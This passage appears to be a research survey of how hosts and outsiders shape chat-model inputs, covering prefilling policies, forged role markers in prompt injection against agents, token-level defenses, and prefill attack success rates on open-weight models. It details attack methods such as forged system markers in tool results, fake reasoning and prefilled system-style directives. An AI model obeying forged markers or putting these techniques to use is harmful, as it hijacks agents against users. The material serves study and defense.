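Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this to produce training data in *Magpie*. They gave Llama 3 chat models only the tokens that come before a user's message, with no example question or instructions. Each model wrote a question and ended it with a stop token. The researchers then put that question into the normal template, followed by the assistant cue, and had the same model answer it. Repeating this with some randomness in token choice gave a different question each time.

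Xu and colleagues generated 4 million questions with answers. More than half of the questions in the larger model's set asked for information, and the rest included creative writing, advice, planning and math. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. On some tasks, a base model they fine-tuned on the data performed about as well as Meta's official chat model of the same size, for which Meta used more than 10 million examples. Companies usually keep such examples private even when they publish the weights, so the method recovers something useful that the companies did not release.

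Fine-tuning often trains a model only on the replies, not on the user messages. The method still produced good questions from models trained this way, which is a little surprising. Xu and colleagues suspect that these models keep an implicit memory of the user messages from training, but leave this for future research.

The host can steer the imaginary user with a system message. If the message describes a math assistant, the model writes math questions, and if the message is in Chinese, it writes questions in Chinese. In longer conversations, the models sometimes stopped writing as the user, especially the smaller 8-billion-parameter model, so the researchers added a system message restating that role.

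A customer cannot do this if the host always adds the assistant cue. OpenAI's Harmony renderer takes the next speaker's role as a setting, and vLLM's code for gpt-oss always sets it to assistant. But vLLM's *GPT OSS* guide also describes a completions interface that takes a prompt without rendering any template. If a host leaves this interface open to customers, they can decide where the prompt stops and gain most of the host's control over the text.

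A host that runs the model from its own program doesn't need an interface. OpenAI's *How to run gpt-oss with vLLM* shows a program that builds the system and developer messages with the Harmony renderer and passes the tokens directly to vLLM's generation function. The Transformers library also allows this. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, normally does the formatting itself, so someone who uses its default settings doesn't write the sequence, even though they own the machine.

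### Choosing tokens for the model

The host controls the text the model receives before it starts generating. It also runs the loop that picks each new token, and it can exclude tokens even when the model assigns them a high probability.

Let A be the set of tokens the host allows at some step. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

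P′(x) = P(x) / P(A), for each token x in A

Here P(A) is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose a host allows only "Yes" and "No" as the first token, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. P(A) is then 0.03, and the new probabilities are about 67% for "Yes" and 33% for "No". The model had put the other 97% on tokens the host has ruled out, perhaps the start of an explanation of why neither answer is right. If the software picks "Yes", the model continues as if it had said yes.

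A host can force the model to output a particular token by allowing only that token. At the start of the reply this has the same effect as a prefill, but a host can also do it in the middle of a sentence. It can also forbid the tokens that end a turn, to keep the model writing after it would have stopped.

A host can do this without bad intentions. Software that guarantees valid JSON, for example, can work by allowing only tokens that keep the output valid at each step. The model then can't answer outside the format, even if an objection or a question would be more appropriate.

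Hosted services let customers produce some of these effects, but only through the settings the service provides, whereas a host can apply any rule to any token. OpenAI's API lets customers require the model to call a tool, or one particular function. Anthropic's lets them specify the JSON format the reply must have and custom strings at which generation should stop. It used to let customers force a tool call on every model, but Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reject such requests.

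### Replies that someone else begins

Companies once advertised prefilling as a feature. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a powerful technique for directing Claude's actions, skipping introductions and keeping Claude in character. Kien Do of the security firm Trend Micro reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS Bedrock blocked prefilling. He had tested models through several providers because a prefill that sounds like agreement can get around a model's safety training. His evidence of blocking is stronger for some of the three than for others.

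| Service | Request that ends in an assistant message | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Rejects it for Claude 4.6 and later, and for Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's documentation |
| OpenAI's API | Rejects it, according to Do | A forum post by an OpenAI engineer |
| AWS Bedrock | Rejected it for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B | Error messages in Do's test |
| Google Vertex AI | Accepted it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, but not for Claude Opus 4.6 | Do's test |
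| Azure OpenAI | Accepted it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Do's test, through a proxy |
| Ollama, vLLM and TGI, self-hosted | Accept it by default | Do's account of the software |

The claim about Anthropic is correct, and it now covers more models than when Do wrote. For these models, the API rejects a prefill with an error stating that the conversation must end with a user message. Anthropic still lists some models from before Claude 4.6, but it has scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, and Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. Haiku 4.5 would then be the only model on the current list that accepts a prefill.

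The one exception is a retry after a refusal. When a Claude model refuses partway through an answer, the API may issue an access code, valid for five minutes, for retrying the request on another model. The customer may then add the partial answer as an assistant message, even if the second model normally rejects prefills, provided the text is what the first model wrote before it refused and the rest of the request matches the original. Anthropic thus allows a prefill here when it can check where the words came from.

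OpenAI's case is less clear. In the forum post, the engineer explained that OpenAI had no plans to allow prefilling because it was effective enough to get around some of the safety training. This is good evidence of the company's intentions, but it doesn't show what happens to a request that ends in an assistant message. OpenAI's API reference lists assistant messages as inputs, with no rule about where they must appear, and the Model Spec allows any sequence of them. For Bedrock, rejections from two models don't establish a rule for the whole service, which also offers Claude and many other models.

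Some of the confusion may come from treating invented turns and prefills as the same thing. A service can accept a final assistant message without letting the model continue it. If the software closes that message with an end marker and then adds a new cue, the model processes the message as its own finished reply and begins another. The message is then an invented turn, which customers can write anyway, rather than a prefill.

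In one of Do's examples from Azure, the supplied text was the beginning of a JSON object, ending with the opening quotation mark of its first value. GPT-4o started a new object with a different field name instead of completing that value. Azure's acceptance of the request is therefore weak evidence that customers could prefill GPT-4o.

vLLM's code for gpt-oss seems to work the same way. It renders every message in the list, including a final assistant message, and then asks the Harmony renderer for a new assistant cue. A customer who sends the beginning of a reply through this path adds a complete turn to the history. To have the model continue the text, the host has to write the sequence itself.

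## How do outsiders forge role markers, and why does the model believe them?

Someone who writes a web page or an online review controls only its text, and can't write tokens, choose roles or invent earlier turns. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, may fetch that text, and the host's software then turns its characters into tokens. If some of those characters spell a role marker, the software may encode them as the reserved token for that marker.

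Suppose an agent looks up reviews of a hotel. The host's software puts the reviews in a tool message and, in many programs, tokenizes them together with the template's own markers. A malicious review can then include markers that end the tool message early and open a system or user message containing an instruction. A model trained on an instruction hierarchy gives that instruction the priority of a system or user message, even though it came from a hotel review.

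The attacker has to know how the model's markers are spelled, but the templates of open-weWight models are public. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) analysed 256 tokenizers drawn from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. With default settings, all of them turned marker characters in a user message into a reserved id.

### Injections in the model's own format

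The usual way to hijack an agent is to hide plain text in something it reads, typically an attention-grabbing sentence followed by an instruction. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) compared this with putting the same text in the target model's own format, with the sentence in a forged system message and the instruction in a forged user message. They tested both methods on InjecAgent, which checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned tool result, and AgentDojo, which runs whole tasks, here in banking, travel booking and the Slack messaging service.

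Across six open-weight models, adding forged role markers to plain-text injections raised average attack success from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. The larger gpt-oss model resisted nearly all plain-text injections on AgentDojo, but forged markers raised attack success from 0.3% to 51.4%. The attack can also disrupt the user's own task. Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of user tasks under the plain-text attack but only 35.0% under the forged one.

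The attack success rate against Grok-2 hardly changed on InjecAgent, going from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template separates roles only lightly, so a forged boundary has less authority. But on AgentDojo the rate rose from 6.1% to 19.3%, so this explanation is incomplete.

An attacker can also forge a whole conversation. The researchers had a model write seven-turn exchanges in which a user and an assistant gradually arrive at the attacker's instruction. These exchanges succeeded in 52.33% of InjecAgent cases on average with forged markers, but in only about 8% as plain text with each speaker's name and a colon, so the persuasion had little effect without the markers.

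Injections in another model's format also worked, and they worked better the more that format resembled the target's. This is harder to explain with reserved tokens, because the target's tokenizer usually treats another model's markers as ordinary text. The target seems to respond partly to how a marker looks, even when the token ID is wrong.

### What escaping removes

Outsiders can also forge markers through a form field, because many applications build prompts by inserting a customer's text into a fixed template. Handlebars, a templating engine originally made for web pages, escapes this text by default, replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with harmless codes. It can also insert the text unchanged.

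Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether this default also protects a prompt. The study ran 5,760 trials on four models with several styles of role marker. In half of the attacks, the inserted text told the model to drop its task and print a code word. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Style of marker | Markers that survive escaping | Success, unescaped | Success, escaped |
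|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the instruction | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | all | 88% | 88% |
| Role name and colon | all | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2, square and angle brackets | a third | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML, angle brackets | none | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3, angle brackets | none | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags, angle brackets | none | 94% | 75% |

Escaping breaks markers made of angle brackets because HTML uses the same characters, but it leaves colons, square brackets and Markdown's hash signs unchanged. An application builder who relies on the default escaping is therefore protected against only some formats, and the Handlebars documentation contains no warning about this. Rashidi counts three of the seven styles as unprotected, apparently including the one with no markers.

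The rows are hard to compare because, in each one, the application's genuine instructions also used that row's format. Model choice mattered more than escaping. Claude Haiku 4.5 never printed the code word, while GPT-3.5 Turbo printed it in 97% of unescaped trials and 91% of escaped ones.

The prompts went to hosted APIs as a single user message, so every marker reached the models as ordinary text. The study therefore measures only the effect of a marker's appearance. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more where the host's software turns markers into reserved tokens, but did not test this.

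### The same characters with different ids

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated a marker's appearance from its id. The marker that opens a turn in Qwen3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, is twelve characters long. A tokenizer can encode it as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Both decode to the same text, so a log of the conversation would look identical in either case.

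For each InjecAgent case, the researchers built prompts with the same bytes but different tokens. The reserved version kept the markers' reserved ids, and the split version encoded them as ordinary text. Splitting also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might change the model's behavior by itself. They therefore added a matched version, which kept the reserved ids but broke up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt was as long as the split one. With S for the attack success rate, the value of the reserved ids is

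Δ = S(matched) − S(split)

The table gives success rates for attacks in which the injected instruction is to call a harmful tool. The plain version names the roles in ordinary words, without markers. The last column gives Δ for attacks that steal data instead.

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain | Δ | Δ, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
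| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, the reserved ids add 39 to 66 percentage points. The extra tokens explain almost none of this, since the matched version stays within 1.7 points of the reserved one throughout. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, a forged marker without its reserved id is slightly worse for the attacker than no marker.

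Zhan and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times on 400 cases and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant in every run. Seven of the eight differences met this standard, and the exception was data theft on Qwen3-8B. To test whether disruption right next to the marker was the cause, they also moved the extra tokens there, and the gap on Llama-3.1 remained above 40 points.

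The effect is smaller on AgentDojo, where the agent has to complete the attacker's whole task. Attack success fell by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B without the reserved ids. These attacks fail more often to begin with, so their success rate has less room to fall.

### Why Qwen3-8B is different

On Qwen3-8B, most of the attack's strength comes from the text of the markers. Capitalizing one letter in each split marker weakened the attack by 39 points on this model, but by less than 10 on any other.

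Qwen3-8B normally reasons before it acts. When the researchers switched its reasoning off, the split attack's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the reserved attack's rose slightly, widening the gap from 8.1 to 49.8 points. In most of the new failures, the model called no tool. It seems that Qwen3-8B needs its reasoning to infer from the text that a new message has begun, whereas the reserved id has its effect without reasoning.

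Reasoning can therefore help an attacker, although in HiddenLayer's tests it helped Gemma 4 keep to the user's request. The models and attacks were different, and neither result implies that reasoning should always have the same effect.

### One vector

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a marker's authority comes from the learned vector for its id. In all 510 harmful-tool cases, they kept the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the vectors at the markers' positions.

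| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Average of the marker's split pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |

The Qwen results are less informative because there was little room for a drop on that model. On Llama-3.1, the attack worked just as well with the vector of the most similar ordinary token, so the authority does not depend on using the right id, or even a reserved one. The attack also worked with the vector of a reserved token that normally marks a tool call.

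The role named after the marker also made little difference. Replacing "system" with "user" in the forged text changed the gap by no more than 3 points on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B. On these models, a forged marker seems to indicate mainly that a new message has begun, and only secondarily whose it is.

This effect probably comes from fine-tuning. The researchers compared three models with the base models they were made from. Base models don't end their turns properly, so the researchers used logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. They subtracted the logit of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool and measured how much reserved markers raised the difference. The increase went from 0.15 before tuning to 7.82 after it on Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 on Qwen3-8B, and from −2.60 to 0.33 on Seed-OSS-36B. All three tuned models favored the reserved markers,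 though two did so only weakly, while none of the base models clearly did.

Zhan and colleagues think this happens because reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries during fine-tuning. The model learns to treat the marker's vector as a sign that a message with instructions is starting, and a forged marker has the same vector.

### Two results that seem to disagree

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), an earlier study of the same question, found no effect when it split Qwen3-8B's markers into single characters. The probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool went from 100.00% to 99.99%. The study concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag, not on reserved tokens.

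Zhan and colleagues repeated the split on their own cases, and it lowered the attacker's actual success on the same model by 54 points. They then measured the probability as the earlier study had, and it again barely moved, falling from 99.998% to 99.860%. On Llama-3.1 the same measure fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. A probability that starts so close to 100% has little room to show an effect. In their reconstruction, the measurement also begins after a prefilled tool-call opening, so it can't count replies that call no tool.

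A similar ceiling helps to explain the results of Yang and colleagues, who also separated appearance from id. They gave models text to classify or answer questions about, and hid in it an instruction to print a code. Averaged over five models, a marker's appearance accounted for 30.4 points and its id for only 7.1. On Llama-3.1-8B the id accounted for 0.3 points, compared with 58 in the other study.

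The difference shrinks once the system message includes a warning to treat the user's text as data. These are the success rates on Llama-3.1-8B:

| System message | No markers | Markers as ordinary text | Markers as reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Task and warning | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |

With the warning, the id raises the injection's success rate by 48 points, but without it the id adds nothing because almost any injection works. The warning's effect varied widely between models. It stopped nearly every attack on Gemma 4 31B, but gpt-oss-20b still followed the hidden instruction in at least 98% of cases, with or without markers.

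### Text that sounds like a role

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer the source of a text mainly from its style. Their main attack, which doesn't need forged markers, uses another model to write fake reasoning in the target's usual style, including a justification for complying. The attacker then puts this reasoning in a user message or a web page.

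They tested this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models complied with 0 to 4% of the requests when asked directly or with standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%, and the GPT-5 models with 17 to 52%. Attacks delivered through a web page to make an agent upload a secret file succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts.

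The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when the researchers had the reasoning rephrased to remove the model's characteristic style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

To see what happens inside the model, Ye and colleagues built role probes. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They recorded the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each token, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from these activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could only learn the differences the markers made.

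They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% with the whole conversation inside a user message. When the researchers put real users' messages inside tool markers in four models, the probes still identified 76 to 88% of that text as the user's.

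The probe readings also predict which attacks succeed. Across 626 attempts with fake reasoning, 9% succeeded in the group that the probe scored as least like reasoning, and 90% succeeded in the group it scored as most like reasoning. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the researchers kept the command fixed and changed only the words around it, for example by stating that the text came from the user. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the probe's reading moved towards the user role.

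This is good evidence that style changes both the model's internal representation and its behavior, but weaker evidence that the change in representation causes the change in behavior. Rephrasing a text changes many things at once, and the researchers did not alter the representation directly. They also probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

### Shortcuts in learning roles

A model may treat forged role markers as real partly because training rewards the right reply, however the model arrived at it. In most training data, role markers coincide with other clues to who is speaking, and the model may learn to rely on those clues instead.

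In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user message could be read either as data for that task or as a separate instruction. The model learned to treat the user message as data, and it resisted many attacks that weren't in its training examples. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the replies stayed largely the same. The model had learned to obey certain kinds of task, regardless of which message contained them.

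Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed this but exposed another shortcut. The model now favored whatever came first in the sequence. Its resistance to one simple attack fell from 100% to below 50% when a general sentence preceded the main instruction in the system message. Putting meaningless tokens before the instruction had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues also found that the later text appears, the less their probes identify it as the system's, even if a system marker directly precedes it.

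Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the markers by training their vectors too, but this had little effect. They got better results by leaving a large gap between the system and user messages in the position numbers, which tell the network where each token is. On one set of attempts to extract the system message, the gap raised resistance from 33% to 62%, while strengthening the markers raised it to 35%. Unlike a marker, which occurs only at the boundary, the gap affects every token after it.

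The same paper casts some doubt on hierarchy training. A GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on data based on OpenAI's 2024 hierarchy refused 99.8% of requests when an instruction to ignore its restrictions was in the user message, and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before this training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training may therefore have taught the model to recognise suspicious sentences rather than roles. However, the models are old, and OpenAI designed its later training data to prevent some shortcuts of this kind.

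### Marker or wording?

All these studies agree that a model cannot reliably identify where a text came from, but they disagree about what it relies on instead. Ye and colleagues report that style overrides even genuine markers. Zhan and colleagues report that, on three of four model families, a forged message gets most of its authority from the reserved id and much less from its wording.

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of models. The probes were used on two gpt-oss models, Nemotron-3 and a larger Qwen3 model, none of which belongs to the three families with large gaps. Where the evidence overlaps, it mostly agrees. Text matters most on Qwen3-8B, which is the exception, and Yang and colleagues found that reserved ids gave attackers no advantage on gpt-oss-20b.

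The studies also measure different things. Some measure whether the model follows an instruction after a forged marker, and the marker makes this more likely even if the role name changes. The probes measure which role the model seems to assign to the text. The model might use a reserved marker to detect that a new message has begun, then rely heavily on style and position to identify the speaker. This is only a guess, though it would fit most of the results. Applying role probes to byte-identical prompts on Llama-3.1 or GLM-4.5 would test it directly.

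### Encoding markers as ordinary text

The host can guard against forged markers by making sure that untrusted text never produces a reserved id. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that encodes the spellings of special tokens as ordinary text. But it only applies to tokens that the model's configuration lists as special, and many configurations leave the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning off that list.

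Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, outsiders can still forge such tool or reasoning markers with the option on. Yang and colleagues found that 56.6% of the tokenizers they studied still allowed forgery with the option on. The gpt-oss and Llama 3.1 configurations don't have this flaw.

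A host that turns on the option may therefore leave open the channel through which agents read untrusted content. Four of the models Zhan and colleagues tested had tool markers that the option doesn't cover. On those models, using the markers' reserved ids strengthened attacks by 9.4 to 19.9 points. An attack limited to them is still 18 to 51 points weaker than a forged system message.

Both groups propose a more thorough fix: encoding untrusted text separately with a copy of the tokenizer that cannot produce reserved ids. This needs no training and does not change text that contains no marker characters. It altered no tokens in 545 ordinary tool results from AgentDojo. But the host has to know which parts of the prompt are untrusted, and the details are easy to get wrong. One obvious shortcut works correctly on the marker strings a programmer would probably test, but it deletes emoji and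 leading spaces.

Deleting or replacing marker characters is simpler but damages legitimate text, such as a question about chat templates. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or redact markers in a passage. The models got 59.9% right with separate encoding, 8.5% with no protection and 2.2% when a filter had deleted the markers.

Safer encoding can also make an attack more successful. In one of their attacks, the injected text forges a system message containing the instruction, then opens a new user message. Removing the reserved ids raised the attack's average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%, and on Llama-3.1-8B from 25.7% to 90.9%. Without the ids, there is no separate system message, and the instruction becomes part of the user message that the model is about to answer.

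A determined attacker can also look for other text that has the same effect. Zhan and colleagues tried more than a hundred replacement spellings per model, none of which produced a reserved id, and tested the most successful one on new cases:

| Model | Best attack without the defense | Best of six fixed respellings, with the defense | Best after a search, with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
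| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

On the three models with large gaps, the best replacement was an ordinary token whose vector is close to the marker's, as the vector test on Llama-3.1 would suggest. Finding that token requires the model's weights and many attempts, so the defense still stops someone who copies the public template. But it can't stop the model from responding to tokens with vectors near the marker's.

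Changing that response means changing the model. Yang and colleagues tested a version of one model that represents instructions and data differently inside the network. Their attacks, which included no such search, almost never worked on it, while a forged system message worked 98.0% of the time on the ordinary version. But the modified version was less accurate on the tasks themselves, at 74.7% compared with 86.1%.

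## What happens when the host writes the first words of the reply?

Outsiders forge role markers because they can't write in the assistant's turn, but a host can add a prefill there, after the cue. The model then continues from the prefill, sometimes giving an answer it would have refused to start on its own.

### The first k tokens

Let x be everything the model reads up to and including the cue, and let y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on be the tokens of the reply. In ordinary generation, the host's software samples every reply token from the model's probabilities, given all the tokens before it:

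yₜ ~ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t = 1, 2, 3, …

With a prefill, the host fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and sampling begins with the next one:

yₜ ~ P(yₜ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, yₖ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t = k + 1, k + 2, …

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) give this definition in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) write it for the whole chat sequence and include the template's tokens in what comes before the reply.

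The second formula has no term for how likely the model was to write the first k tokens itself. Suppose that a model, asked for something it should refuse, opens with words of agreement in one of every 10,000 replies, and complies 60% of the time after such an opening. In ordinary generation, it would open with agreement and then comply in 0.006% of replies, so someone who asked 115 times would have about a 0.7% chance of seeing this happen. If the host writes the agreement, the same model with the same weights has a 60% chance of complying on the first attempt.

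### Formats, unfinished answers and experiments

Prefilling is best known as a way to set a reply's format, as when an opening brace leads a model to write JSON. A host can also use it to resume an answer that hit a length limit, by supplying the unfinished text as a prefill and restarting the loop. If the host kept the token ids, the next token comes from the same probabilities as in an uninterrupted reply. If it kept only the text, the tokenizer may split the last word differently, and the continuation can start badly.

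Researchers use prefills to put a model in situations it would rarely reach on its own. In one kind of safety test, evaluators write earlier assistant turns in which the model has begun to misbehave, then check whether it continues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that depend on prefilled or edited output, including AI control, in which operators supervise a model they don't trust and may replace parts of what it writes.

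Experiments that use prefilled text can give distorted results if the model notices the insertion. Wang and Mahajan's team collected 1,527 low-stakes choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven rephrasings and prefilled an argument for the other option. They then asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its words. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly reported an insertion in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never reported its own words as inserted. When the inserted text was in its reasoning, the model moved away from the prefilled position in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those cases it didn't report an insertion.

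In a test with prefilled misbehavior, Opus 4.5 denied writing the misbehavior in 88% of the conversations. A model that declines to continue because it doesn't think it wrote the earlier words could look better behaved than it is. But the researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 misbehaving this badly without a prefill, so they couldn't check how often it would also deny writing words that were its own.

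Smaller open models seem to detect prefills less often. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) prefilled replies to harmful requests in ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then asked each model whether it had meant its answer or given it by accident. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant the answer 25.3% of the time on average. The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the larger Qwen3 models almost always said no, whether or not it contained a prefill.

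### A test of 50 models

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, ran the largest study of prefilling as an attack. They tested 50 open-weight models from six companies on ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Thirteen of the 50 are base models, which have not been trained to refuse, so the results from the other 37 are more informative.

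The researchers defined 23 strategies for beginning a reply, none tailored to a particular model. Some agree to the request, some claim an authority or a harmless purpose, and some start the answer itself. A version of Google's Gemma 3 that others had modified to stop refusing requests wrote the openings for 20 of the strategies. Short programs produced the openings for the other three by distorting existing ones, for instance by reversing the words. Each strategy had five variants, so there were 115 openings for every request.

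Two automated judges read each reply without seeing the prefill. The first, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, scored from 0 to 5 how much the reply would help someone do harm, and a reply needed at least 4 to count as harmful. The second, Qwen3Guard 8B, labelled each reply as harmful or not. Unless stated otherwise, the results given here are the main ones, which count an attack as successful only if both judges judged the reply harmful. The researchers also read some of the replies and found a few errors in both directions, which they didn't think affected the overall trends.

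For the baseline, each model received the same requests 115 times with no prefill. Many models occasionally comply if asked often enough, so a baseline of one plain request would have made the prefills look more effective than they were.

### The best strategy or any strategy

The study reports two success rates. In both, a strategy works on a request if at least one of its five variants gets a harmful reply. The first rate is the share of requests on which the best single strategy works. The second is the share on which any of the 23 works:

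best = the highest, over all strategies, of (requests on which that strategy works) / 179

any = (requests on which at least one strategy works) / 179

The second rate can't be lower than the first, and is often much higher because different strategies succeed on different requests. If each of 23 strategies worked on a random 20% of requests, independently of the others, at least one would work on 1 − 0.8²³, or 99.4%, of requests. Real strategies overlap more than independent ones would, so the effect is smaller. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most effective strategy works on 32.4% of requests, and at least one works on 75.4%.

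The table gives the rates for large models from each family. The baseline for the best strategy is the most successful of 23 groups of five plain requests.

| Model | Best, no prefill | Best, prefill | Any, no prefill | Any, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (May 2025 update) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
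| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 88.3% | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, empty reasoning stage | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100.0% |

For DeepSeek-R1, repetition alone raises the rate from 53.6% to 83.2%, so its 99.4% is less striking than Kimi's 100%, which starts from 8.9%.

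The "any" rate applies to a persistent host. Someone who runs the weights can make as many attempts as they like, but they still have to recognise a useful reply among 115, which may be difficult without knowing the answer. The "best" rate is probably closer to what an ordinary host would get by copying one method known to work.

Results were broadly similar on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that also covers subjects such as hate and disinformation. At least one strategy worked on 79.6% of these requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking and 94.9% for gpt-oss-120b with an empty reasoning stage.

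### Size and choice of words

Larger models are not generally more resistant to prefilling. Among the Llama 3.1 Instruct models, the larger ones refuse direct requests more often when there is no prefill. The rate for the best group of five plain requests falls from 67.0% with 8 billion parameters to 36.3% with 70 billion and 23.5% with 405 billion. With the best prefill strategy, this difference almost disappears, and the rates are 93.3%, 93.3% and 91.1%.

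In one group, the Qwen3 thinking models of July 2025, the larger models did worse. At least one strategy worked on 69.8% of requests to the 4-billion-parameter model and 84.4% of requests to the 235-billion-parameter model. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, may contribute to this difference. But gpt-oss also has this design, and its two sizes scored almost the same.

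The wording of the prefill mattered more. Across six recent models, general words of agreement worked on 19.6% of requests on average, and agreement that named the request worked on 47.1%. An invented scholarly citation and the opening of a set of instructions each worked on about 67%. Imitating a system-level directive that approved the request was the most effective strategy, at 73.7%.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives assistant messages no authority, so a model should give no weight to a directive in its own reply. Such a directive may work because it looks official, which would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's source from its style. But the prefilled reply also includes agreement to the request, and the study doesn't test the directive and the agreement separately.

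### Text in the reasoning stage or in the answer

With a reasoning model, the host can either begin the reasoning or close the reasoning stage and begin the answer.

The first method worked on most of the reasoning models in the study. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking typically wrote the harmful content in their reasoning, and often then refused in the answer. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successes because the reasoning was usually well organised, with numbered steps or code that would run. A service that shows users only the answer would have shown them a refusal, but a host sees the whole sequence, so the refusal doesn't keep the harmful content from the host.

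The second method, which puts the prefill after a closed reasoning stage, also worked, though the replies were often less detailed. It worked better than the first method against some models and worse against others. The best strategy's success rate rose from 55.3% to 89.4% on Qwen3-14B but fell from 96.1% to 66.5% on DeepSeek-R1. Newer Qwen models mostly kept reasoning after the marker that was supposed to end it.

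The two gpt-oss models show the largest contrast. Harmony puts reasoning in the analysis channel and the answer in the final channel, and the researchers tried three arrangements on gpt-oss-120b:

| What the host writes | Any, no prefill text | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill in the analysis channel | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| Empty analysis channel, prefill in the final channel | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
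| No analysis channel, prefill in the final channel | 18.4% | 77.7% | 98.3% |

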